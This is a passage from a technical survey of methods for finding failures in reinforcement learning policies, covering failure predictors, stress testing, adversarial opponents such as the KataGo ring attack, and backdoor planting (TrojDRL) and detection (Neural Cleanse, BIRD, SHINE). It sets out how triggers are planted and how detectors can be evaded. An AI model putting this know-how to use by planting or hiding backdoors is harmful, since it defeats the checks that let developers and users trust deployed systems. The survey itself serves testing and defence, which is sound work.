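Here T is the number of tests, cₜ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and Z is the average of √f over random starting states. If the method accepts one state with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.05, a failure from the second counts ten times as much as a failure from the first.

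For the humanoid, the predictor-guided method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. If the predictor gives a very low score to a kind of starting state that does cause failures, the method will rarely test such states and will usually underestimate the failure rate.

### Searching with the predictor

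Uesato's method chooses the best candidate from a random batch. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, instead change a configuration step by step to raise its predicted probability of failure. Their tool, INDAGO, makes this prediction with a surrogate, a small neural network that takes less compute than running the policy. They train the surrogate on the configurations and outcomes of the policy's training episodes, leaving out the earliest ones because an untrained policy fails almost everywhere.

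INDAGO then improves configurations by genetic search or by hill climbing, which repeatedly tries several small changes and keeps the best. It can start from random configurations or from failures in the training log. One version calculates how strongly each parameter affects the prediction and changes the most influential one. Suppose a parking policy failed during training when a car was parked beside its target space, but later learned to handle that case. It might fail again if its own car starts out facing the opposite way. INDAGO tries many such changes on the surrogate and runs the policy only on the final configuration.

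The surrogates were not very accurate. On a parking task, only 24% of the configurations the surrogate labelled as failures were recorded failures, and it identified only 17% of all recorded failures. On a walking humanoid task, these figures were 62% and 48%. Biagiola and Tonella argue that the search needs only rough guidance from the surrogate. INDAGO found 50% more failures than Uesato's method of choosing from random batches, across parking, the humanoid and a self-driving car called DonkeyCar.

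The search can still produce many versions of one failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses this with INDAGO-Nexus, which adds a second objective that favours configurations unlike those already found.

### DreamTest and its learned world model

INDAGO's surrogate makes its prediction directly from a configuration, without using what happened during the episode. *DreamTest* replaces it with a world model, a neural network that learns from the observations, actions and rewards in the training log to predict how an episode unfolds. Given a new configuration, the model predicts the policy's first action, the resulting state, the next action and so on, without running the policy or the simulator.

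At each imagined step t, the model estimates the probability dₜ that the episode ends there and the probability yₜ that such an ending is a failure. The score of one imagined episode is

s = Σ Sₜ₋₁ × dₜ × yₜ,

where Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the episode has lasted until step t. For example, let an episode last at most three steps, with d = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and y = 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The probabilities of ending at each step are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.27 = 0.65. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined episodes. It then uses the result either to rank random configurations or to guide INDAGO's two search methods.

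The table shows the average number of new failures in 50 simulator runs. The surrogate results are for groups of ten models and use the search method that worked best with each surrogate.

| Task | Random testing or MDPFuzz | Best competing surrogate | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | under 1 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | at most 4 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| DonkeyCar | under 1 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

DreamTest's lead over the best competing surrogate is statistically significant on parking and DonkeyCar but not on the humanoid. Imagining the episode made the most difference on DonkeyCar, where removing that step lowered a standard measure of how well the scores rank failures above passes from 0.393 to 0.177. On the humanoid, the same measure barely changed, from 0.210 to 0.205, probably because the starting posture largely determines whether the robot falls.

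The comparison with MDPFuzz applies only to very small budgets. Fifty runs give a fuzzer little feedback, whereas the surrogates had already learned from thousands of logged episodes. Random testing on DonkeyCar found fewer than one failure in 50 runs, which is puzzling because the final policy failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks that the team reran. At that rate, 50 similar tracks should produce about six failures. The random generator may have produced easier tracks than those in the log.

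DreamTest takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train one world model, and about 30 seconds to score 3,000 configurations. It also predicts the policy's actions from old records instead of running the policy. These predictions are least accurate on DonkeyCar, where the policy drives from camera images.

### Outdated labels and repeated failures

*DreamTest* identifies two problems in earlier evaluations of surrogates. One is that training logs contain outdated labels. To measure how many labels had changed, the team reran most of the logged configurations on the final policies.

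| Task | Configurations rerun | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% to 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% to 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% to 12.8% |

Only 2% of the parking labels changed, but failures were so rare that the changes removed about 60% of them. A surrogate that correctly predicted the removed failures would have received credit for finding weaknesses that no longer existed. On the humanoid, almost equal numbers of labels changed in each direction. Each label came from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

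A search that starts from known failures may also simply return them. On DonkeyCar, genetic search with DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of logged failures. Nearly all of the 3.8 new failures showed the same behaviour. Ranking random tracks with the same surrogate found 12.2 new failures and about five kinds of behaviour. A more accurate surrogate may make this problem worse, because it keeps the search close to a known failure.

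Earlier evaluations counted these repeats, so some of INDAGO's 50% advantage may come from them. Active search still helps on some tasks. With INDAGO's type of surrogate and repeats excluded, genetic search found 11.2 failures on parking, compared with 2.7 for ranking. On DonkeyCar, ranking found slightly more failures, 6.4 compared with 5.5.

The rule for excluding repeats is also lenient. A configuration counts as new if any parameter differs after rounding to four decimal places, so moving a car by a millimetre can be enough. The team therefore also grouped the failures by behaviour.

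### Testing the hardest cases first

A tester without a training log can still use knowledge of the task. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, published in July 2026, introduces Prior Random Testing (PRT). The tester marks the values of each parameter that should make the task hardest. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, for instance, the hardest starts have the pole's tilt and speed at the edges of their permitted ranges. PRT tests those regions early and otherwise spreads its tests evenly.

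To choose a new test case, PRT finds the parameter with the largest gap between tested values and places a new value in that gap. It then looks only at earlier tests close to that value and chooses the next parameter in the same way. Suppose a parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and PRT has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The value 0.5 is 0.2 away from its nearest neighbours, while 1 is 0.3 away from 0.7, so PRT tries a value near 1. This rule favours the edges of the range. If the hardest cases lie in the middle, the tester can apply a formula that swaps the middle and the edges.

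PRT doesn't use the policy's results, so a tester could write all the test cases in advance. This makes it fast, but also means it doesn't follow up on near misses.

The experiment used policies that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests, a lower rate than in the fuzzer comparisons described earlier. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
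|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

PRT needed the fewest tests on every task except MountainCar. On Cart Pole, every successful episode has the same return, so return can't guide the search towards failures, and methods that relied on it did worse than random testing. On MountainCar, low returns surround the failures and help MDPFuzz find them, but its count of 96 tests excludes the 2,000 passing cases it needed in preparation.

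In MountainCar, the tester's guess was slightly wrong. The tester marked a start at rest near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, as the hardest case, but most failures were close to −0.3. PRT still beat random testing because it also covers the rest of the range.

Its advantage is less certain on the humanoid, where the differences from CureFuzz and quality-diversity search were not statistically significant. A humanoid test case has 47 parameters. Testing every combination of two values per parameter would take 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) tests, so no practical number of tests can cover the space evenly. The experiment also measured only how quickly each method found its first failure, and the fastest method may not be the best at finding many.

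### When failures resemble earlier or nearby ones

Failure predictors assume that the final policy has trouble with the same kinds of situations as its earlier versions. Searches that start from old failures assume that new failures are close to the old ones. Both assumptions are most plausible when failures come from the difficulty of the task.

The failure maps in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* support this explanation. They cover Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and MountainCar, with policies trained by three different algorithms for each task. Within each task, many failures formed solid blocks in the regions the testers had expected to be hard, whichever algorithm was used. If separately trained policies fail in the same places, earlier versions of a single policy probably do too. The maps also contained isolated failures outside these blocks, which a search around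 known failures could easily miss. The pattern may not hold for more complicated tasks, since these three have only two to four parameters.

The failure-rate estimates of Uesato and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they agreed with the results of millions of random episodes. A predictor that had missed a major type of failure would usually have produced too low an estimate, so on those two tasks the weaker policies had failed in most of the ways that mattered. Uesato and colleagues' replay experiment shows why the predictor has to generalise, since training can fix a particular starting state without fixing the underlying weakness.

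A predictor is less reliable on configurations unlike those in its log. DreamTest's score for distinguishing failures from passes on parking fell from 0.82 to 0.63 (0.5 is guessing) when the target was a space missing from the surrogate's training data. Unusual starting positions caused almost no drop. Some parking configurations changed from passes to failures, which suggests that later training can also create weaknesses that don't appear in the log.

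For natural failures, the assumption is therefore reasonable if the log covers the relevant situations and the starting state strongly affects the outcome. It is weak for isolated failures and for those that depend mainly on chance events later in the episode. A predictor trained only on ordinary episodes has no examples of an injected trigger.

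## Searching over disturbances and opponent behaviour within an episode

Some failures depend mainly on what happens after an episode starts. A walking robot may cope with any terrain but fall if two gusts of wind hit it half a second apart. To find such a failure, a tester can choose a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or a move by another vehicle, at every time step.

The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With three disturbances to choose from at each step, a 10-step episode has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences and a 50-step episode has about 7 × 10²³. At a million episodes per second, running all the 50-step sequences would take about 23 billion years. If the disturbances are continuous, each step instead adds dimensions to the search space. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki,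 Schlichting et al., 2024) tests an F-16 autopilot by adding noise to six measurements at each of 200 steps, so each test case consists of 1,200 numbers.

A step-by-step search can reuse some of its results. If two sequences share their first 30 disturbances, they reach the same state after those 30, so any earlier results from that state apply to both.

### Adaptive stress testing

A tester with full control of the environment can nearly always cause a crash, for instance by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely failure. They assume a model p(x | s), which gives the probability (or, for continuous disturbances, the density) of disturbance x in state s. The aim is to maximise

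p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}),

on the condition that the episode ends in a failure.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a second Markov decision process, in which the tester is the learning agent. The tester observes the state and picks a disturbance, and the simulator, which contains the system under test, computes the next state. The tester's reward is

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the episode ends in a failure;
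- −d if the episode ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step.

The logarithm of a probability is zero for an event that is certain and more negative the less likely the event, so each unlikely disturbance lowers the tester's total. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the tester gets the highest total from the most likely failure, provided the bonus is large enough. Rewards are not discounted, because discounting would count later disturbances less than earlier ones.

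Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian over three time steps. At each step, the car's sensor has no error with probability 0.90, a small error with probability 0.09 and a large error with probability 0.01. The bonus is 10, and d is in metres.

| Run | Sensor errors | Outcome | Sum of log-probabilities | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One small | Hits the pedestrian | −2.62 | 10 | 7.38 |
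| B | Two large | Hits the pedestrian | −9.32 | 10 | 0.68 |
| C | One small, at a different step | Misses by 3 m | −2.62 | −3 | −5.62 |
| D | None | Misses by 20 m | −0.32 | −20 | −20.32 |

Run A outranks run B because its errors are 810 times as likely. Ranking run C above run D steers the search towards near misses before it has found any failure. The bonus must be large enough to rank collisions above near misses. With a bonus of 0, run B would score −9.32, and its collision would rank below the near miss in run C.

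Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the tester. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences it has tried as a tree. In each run it follows the tree from the start, and at each branching point s it picks the disturbance x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q is the average total reward the search has obtained after that choice, N(s) is the number of visits to the branching point, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search has chosen x there. The second term favours disturbances the search has rarely tried. Once the run leaves the tree, the search picks disturbances at random until the run ends.

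The aircraft software under test does not expose its internal state, so the search cannot save a situation and return to it. Instead, the search chooses the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same run, so the method needs only black-box access.

### Near collisions between aircraft

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres when they were not following an instruction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

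Lee and colleagues used tree search on 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near collisions in 18. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs for each encounter, they found near collisions in 25 out of 100. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The starting positions were likely to lead to a conflict and the search kept the worst run from each encounter, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

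In several cases, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages and flew on at the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The likelihood ranking is only as accurate as the disturbance model. Some failures required a pilot to dive suddenly at a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues judge these failures to be even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the early warnings that real pilots receive.

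They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel and rewarded the tester for making one fail while the other stayed safe. From 2,700 encounters, the search returned 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, it returned 39 in which only TCAS failed. Like the differential checks described earlier, this method isolates failures that the two systems don't share, but it searches for them from the start instead of discarding shared failures afterwards.

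### Sampling many likely failures

Adaptive stress testing tends to return many versions of one failure. Delecki and colleagues' diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) aims to sample the whole range of failures in proportion to their likelihood. It draws disturbance sequences from the noise model, simulates them and keeps the 30% or 50% with the lowest robustness. It then trains a diffusion model to generate sequences with a specified robustness, and samples from that model at lower robustness values. Repeating these steps moves the samples towards failure.

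On a lunar lander with a hand-written controller, about one in 1.8 million random runs failed. DiFS was limited to 100,000 simulations, too few for random testing to be likely to find a failure. After training, 67% of its samples failed, and they came close to 88% of the failures in a reference set. Adaptive stress testing had a higher failure rate, 91%, but its samples came close to only 3% of the reference failures. Delecki and colleagues needed two billion random simulations to collect the reference set, so this check is rarely practical.

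*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds noise to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. The table gives the results after training.

| Method | Episodes | Collision rate | Average log-probability of the noise |
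|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing found many collisions, but its noise was vastly less probable than that of DiFS under the same model, with log-probabilities differing by about 1,400. The reward settings explain part of this gap. In preliminary tests, a penalty of 10,000 for ending without a collision gave a 96% collision rate, while a penalty of 500 gave much more likely noise but a collision rate of only 45%.

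The comparison with random sampling also leaves out much of the simulation involved. Each method first trained for 1,000 episodes, and the preliminary tests ran adaptive stress testing for 300 episodes in each of 15 configurations, which together is more simulation than random sampling received. Random sampling still seems unlikely to have caught up, since its 2,000 episodes without a collision put the true collision rate below about 0.15%.

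Warner and colleagues class four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. This classification may overlook some real mistakes. The required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so an earlier reaction might have prevented some of these collisions.

They treat their noise model as a safety specification rather than measuring a real sensor's noise, and argue that any sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. The argument is weaker for persistent errors, because a small constant offset could degrade the truck's control more than larger independent random errors, which partly cancel out over time.

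Common failures can also crowd out rare ones. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a model trained on cars entering a junction from four directions. Failures involving cars from the north were so frequent that the model missed the others, and the team had to train a separate model for each direction.

### Minimising the robustness score

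Falsification searches for the input with the lowest robustness score, regardless of how likely that input is. The score is the margin by which a run meets or violates its requirement. Any general-purpose optimiser can do this search by repeatedly proposing an input, simulating it and checking the score until it falls below zero.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The tester sets the throttle at seven points over 50 seconds and the brake at three, and the simulator fills in the rest. Each input therefore has ten numbers, instead of the thousands needed to set both controls separately at every moment. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the time limit and a score of 0.4. Full throttle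 throughout gives 120.2 and a score of −0.2, which is a violation.

This simplification also makes some failures impossible to find. The throttle points are about eight seconds apart, so the search cannot try a quick tap on the pedal and will miss any failure that occurs only after one.

Simulated annealing is a common optimiser. It makes random changes to the input and always accepts one that lowers the score. In its standard form, it accepts a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during the search. A change that raises the score by 0.2 has a 67% chance of acceptance at T = 0.5 but only a 2% chance at T = 0.05. The high temperature early in the search lets the optimiser leave a region where every small change raises the score.

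Simulated annealing can still get stuck. In the experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), it found violations of the requirements in 55% to 90% of searches and missed existing violations in the rest.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replace the optimiser with a large language model, which reads the signal names as well as the scores. On benchmarks from a yearly competition, it needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 requirements. On six, it usually found a violation at the first attempt, before receiving any score. This suggests that the model could guess how to violate those requirements from the signal names alone, as with "throttle" and "speed" in the example above. A trained policy's weaknesses are often much harder to guess from the names of its inputs.

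A tester can also train a second policy, an adversary, to choose the disturbances, rewarding it with the negative of the first policy's reward. Training takes more computation than a single search, but the adversary can then attack new situations without starting again. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point five metres in either direction, their trained adversary still caused a collision in all 100 episodes for each direction.

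A weak adversary can make a policy look safe. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared 432 settings of one learned attack on six defended policies. The strongest 5% of settings for one policy were mostly different from those for another, so the tester has to retune the adversary for each policy.

### Small changes to the observation

With white-box access, a tester can calculate which change to an observation most disrupts the policy. The fast gradient sign method, which MARLSafe uses, replaces the observation o with

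o′ = o + ε × sign(∇L(o)).

L is a loss that rises as the policy becomes less likely to take its best action, and ε is the largest permitted change to each pixel. Every pixel changes by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, repeats this in smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε.

Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the loss. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the gradient at each is 0.01 in size, and ε is 0.01. Shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss then raises it by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random noise of the same size typically changes the loss by only about √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, because most of the effects cancel out.

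A failure under such a perturbation may therefore be weak evidence that the policy will fail in deployment. Rain, dirt and electrical noise are not optimised against the policy using its gradient. An attacker could use the gradient, but someone able to alter every frame the network receives could often do damage more simply.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about the board game Go. Lan and colleagues (2022) made the Go program KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board. The altered record showed KataGo as having just chosen a poor move, which would not happen in a real game. An attacker who could force a program to play a particular move could also make it resign.

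### Opponents trained to beat a fixed policy

Wang and colleagues allow the attacker only legal moves. They train an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to beat one fixed policy (the victim) but need not play well in general. Their main victim is KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

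The attacker can query KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights or gradients. It learns from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only its own moves as training data. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against a strong version of KataGo and learn little, so training begins against an early version. Whenever the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or to one that searches more.

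The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker against the protected version.

The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo often predicts a win with over 99% confidence until a move or so before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a superhuman level. When KataGo used ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or about 2,200 days on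 one graphics processor, which is far more than the fuzzing runs described earlier used.

Human amateurs can beat the attacker, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than through skill. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from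 small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. The table shows the win rate of ring attacks trained against each version.

| Version of the victim | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
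| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences exactly, because more search also makes KataGo harder to beat. According to *Beyond the Board*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when that version used 65,536 visits.

The defences made attacks harder without stopping them. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of games to the final one, which was trained with 26% of the compute used to train the defended version. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5%, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which could be made to give away two stones for no benefit. An attack using this weakness won 91% of games at 512 visits.

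Protecting KataGo against one known attack was easy, so a tester has to train a new attacker against each repaired version. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern outside Go, where retrained attackers defeated policies that had learned to resist earlier attackers.

The ring weakness resembles a backdoor, although nobody planted it, because an opponent can learn to produce a rare pattern that defeats an otherwise extremely strong policy. An attacker can also plant such a weakness deliberately, so that a particular sequence of opponent moves activates it. Ordinary use is unlikely to reveal either kind of weakness quickly. Go players had used KataGo for analysis and practice since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their attack.

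## Reconstructing trigger patches by optimising over observations

Trigger inversion optimises a change to the observation until the policy misbehaves, so it can find triggers that the environment never produces, such as the greyed-out corner in Atari Boxing. The method comes from image classification, and adapting it to policies has proved difficult.

### The patch that TrojDRL plants

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in policies that play six Atari games. Their trigger changes each pixel of an observation s as follows:

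s′ = (1 − m)s + md.

The mask m is 1 in a 3 × 3 square at the top left of the screen and 0 elsewhere. The pattern d is a shade that stands out from the background.

During training, the attacker adds this patch to a few observations and changes the reward. In a targeted attack, the policy receives +1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. In an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces the policy's action with a random one and always gives +1, so the policy learns to act at random when the patch appears. Targeted attacks worked when the attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million states (0.025%). They also worked when the attacker controlled only the observations and rewards, as the supplier of a simulator might.

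With the patch on screen, the targeted policies chose the attacker's action at least 99% of the time. To measure the damage in Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues picked a random moment and kept the patch on screen until the policy lost a life. The backdoored policies lost it after 20 to 26 time steps on average, and a clean policy after 723. Without the patch, the backdoored policies lasted 621 to 741 steps, at least as long as the clean policy's 613.

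### The smallest patch that forces an output

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues designed a search for trigger patches in image classifiers. Suppose a backdoor makes a classifier label any traffic sign with a certain sticker as "speed limit". A change the size of the sticker is then enough to make it label every stop sign and yield sign "speed limit", while making it give them all a label that has no backdoor should require changing a large part of each image.

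For each label y, the method looks for the mask m and pattern d that minimise

Σ ℓ(y, f((1 − m)x + md)) + λ‖m‖₁,

where the sum runs over many clean images x. The loss ℓ is large when the classifier f does not output y, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the patch. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can adjust it gradually using gradients. This requires white-box access. The optimiser also adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

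The search finds an input that activates the backdoor, but it may not be the attacker's trigger. For a classifier of handwritten digits with a 16-pixel trigger, the search found a similar patch of size 12. For two face-recognition models with triggers of about 3,500 pixels, designed to excite particular neurons, it found patches of sizes 311 and 574 in other parts of the image.

### Finding the unusually small mask

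The search produces one mask for each label, and the next step is to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. Each mask's anomaly index is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 marks an outlier, and only outliers with unusually small sizes count as evidence of a backdoor.

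The table shows this calculation for an invented policy with five actions. The median size is 64. The distances, in order, are 0, 6, 6, 18 and 55, so the MAD is 6 and the divisor is 8.90.

| Target action | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 55 | 6.18 |
| B | 58 | 6 | 0.67 |
| C | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 6 | 0.67 |
| E | 82 | 18 | 2.02 |

The test flags action A. It ignores E, whose index is also above 2, because E's mask is larger than the median.

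All six backdoored classifiers in the original experiments had an index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. The test also flagged 23 harmless labels in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels.

The test is less reliable for a game with four actions. If a clean policy has mask sizes of 40, 60, 62 and 64, the MAD is only 2 and the smallest mask has an index of 7.1, so one action that is slightly easier to provoke would cause a false alarm. An untargeted backdoor can also escape detection. If it made all four masks small, say 9, 10, 11 and 12, no index would exceed about 1.

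When Kiourti and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to Breakout, it recovered a patch close to the real trigger for the targeted attack. For the untargeted attack, it returned a different patch for each of the four actions, and none was the trigger.

### What changes when the target is a policy

Classifiers usually come with labelled test images, but nobody has a list of the correct action for every game screen. Testers therefore run the policy, save its observations and actions, and use each action as the label for its observation. If the action is a steering angle, there is no finite list of labels to try. Kiourti and colleagues noted in 2019 that every known defence relied on discrete outputs.

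The saved observations also need to be clean. They come from running the policy in an environment, and if the attacker supplied that environment, some of them may already contain the trigger.

A changed action may also be harmless. If a patch makes the policy move the paddle the wrong way in Breakout while the ball is at the top of the screen, the policy may have time to correct the mistake. An objective that counts changed actions still gives this patch the same score as one that loses the game.

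### BIRD: searching for a patch that raises the expected return

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, replaced the target label with the policy's own estimate of its future reward. The attacker rewards the policy for misbehaving when the trigger is present, so the value network, which estimates expected return, may learn that triggered states are valuable. BIRD looks for a perturbation Δ that maximises

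average of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) − λ₁R₁(Δ) − λ₂R₂(Δ)

over the states s that the policy visits in a clean environment. Here Q is the estimated return of the chosen action. R₁ is the total size of the perturbation, and R₂ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours solid patches over scattered dots. The objective needs no list of target actions, so it also works when actions are continuous.

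BIRD draws each element of Δ from a probability distribution and shifts the distributions towards perturbations that score higher. It doesn't use the value network's gradient, because that could produce a patch that fools the value network without changing the policy's actions.

The next step measures actual harm. BIRD runs the policy with and without the reconstructed patch and calculates

φ = (return with patch − return without patch) / maximum difference in return.

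The method reports a backdoor if φ is −0.9 or lower. In the original Breakout experiments, the true trigger cut the average return from 298 to 8. If the maximum difference were 300, φ would be −0.97. A reconstructed patch that lowered the return only to 100 would give −0.66, and the method would classify the policy as clean.

In each of nine settings, Chen, Guo and colleagues tested five backdoored and five clean policies. They measured detection by the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with false alarms and missed backdoors. BIRD scored 0.909 on the Atari game Qbert, 1.000 on a team combat game and 0.667 on the robot game You-Shall-Not-Pass. When the researchers judged the same perturbations by size instead of lost return, the scores fell to 0.571, 0.347 and 0.263.

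With five backdoored and five clean policies, a detector that flagged all ten would score 0.667, and BIRD did no better than that on the robot game. The scores for patch size are puzzling, because the team says it tuned the size threshold for the best result. That should have given at least 0.667, since a threshold high enough to flag every policy would score that much.

To remove a backdoor, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed patch. It then retrains the policy with the patch present and the true reward restored, while keeping its behaviour on clean states close to the original. This raised the Breakout policies' average score with the true trigger on screen from 8 to 269. In the team combat game, retraining without the reset left the win rate under the true trigger at 6.7%, compared with 90.7% for the full method. The reconstructed patch evidently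 differed enough from the true trigger that learning to ignore it did not teach the policy to ignore the true trigger.

BIRD mainly assumes that the trigger raises the estimated return, but an attacker can violate this assumption. The SleeperNets reward described earlier makes the target action worth exactly 1 in a triggered state. If an ordinary state is worth 5, adding the trigger lowers the estimate, so BIRD's search should move away from the trigger. An attacker could also supply a clean value network with the backdoored policy, a possibility that Chen, Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

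### SHINE: explaining failures that have already happened

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, assumed that the defender has no clean environment at all. Their method needs recordings of episodes in which the trigger has already appeared and made the policy fail. It then works backwards:

1. Fit a model that predicts each episode's result from its time steps, and use the model's weights to pick out the steps that mattered most in the failed episodes.
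2. Collect the observations and actions from those steps.
3. Find a mask that hides as much of these observations as possible while the policy still chooses the same actions.
4. Average the pixel values that remain visible. This is the reconstructed trigger. Discard it if it covers more than a small share of the observation, such as 5%.
5. Retrain the policy to earn more in the poisoned environment, while limiting how far its behaviour changes on states that don't contain the trigger.

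Whereas Neural Cleanse adds pixels to a clean observation until the action changes, SHINE masks out pixels in a suspicious observation for as long as the action stays the same. If the policy selects "left" only because of a grey square, SHINE can mask the ball, the paddles and the score without changing the action.

Yuan and colleagues measured how well the reconstructed triggers overlapped with the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. SHINE scored at least 0.997 on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, while Neural Cleanse scored between 0.217 and 0.296. SHINE still scored 0.978 on Pong with just 20 failed and 180 successful episodes. The method, which Yuan and colleagues describe as "postmortem", does not help a tester find a backdoor before deployment, because someone has to activate the trigger first.

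They also reported large gains from retraining. In environments where the trigger appeared at random, the average score rose from −0.01 to 0.73 on Pong and from 16.4 to 28.6 on Breakout. Part of the Breakout gain may have come from the extra training, since applying SHINE to a Breakout policy with no backdoor in the same kind of environment also raised its score, from 19.5 to 25.0.

### Black-box recovery by rare-event simulation

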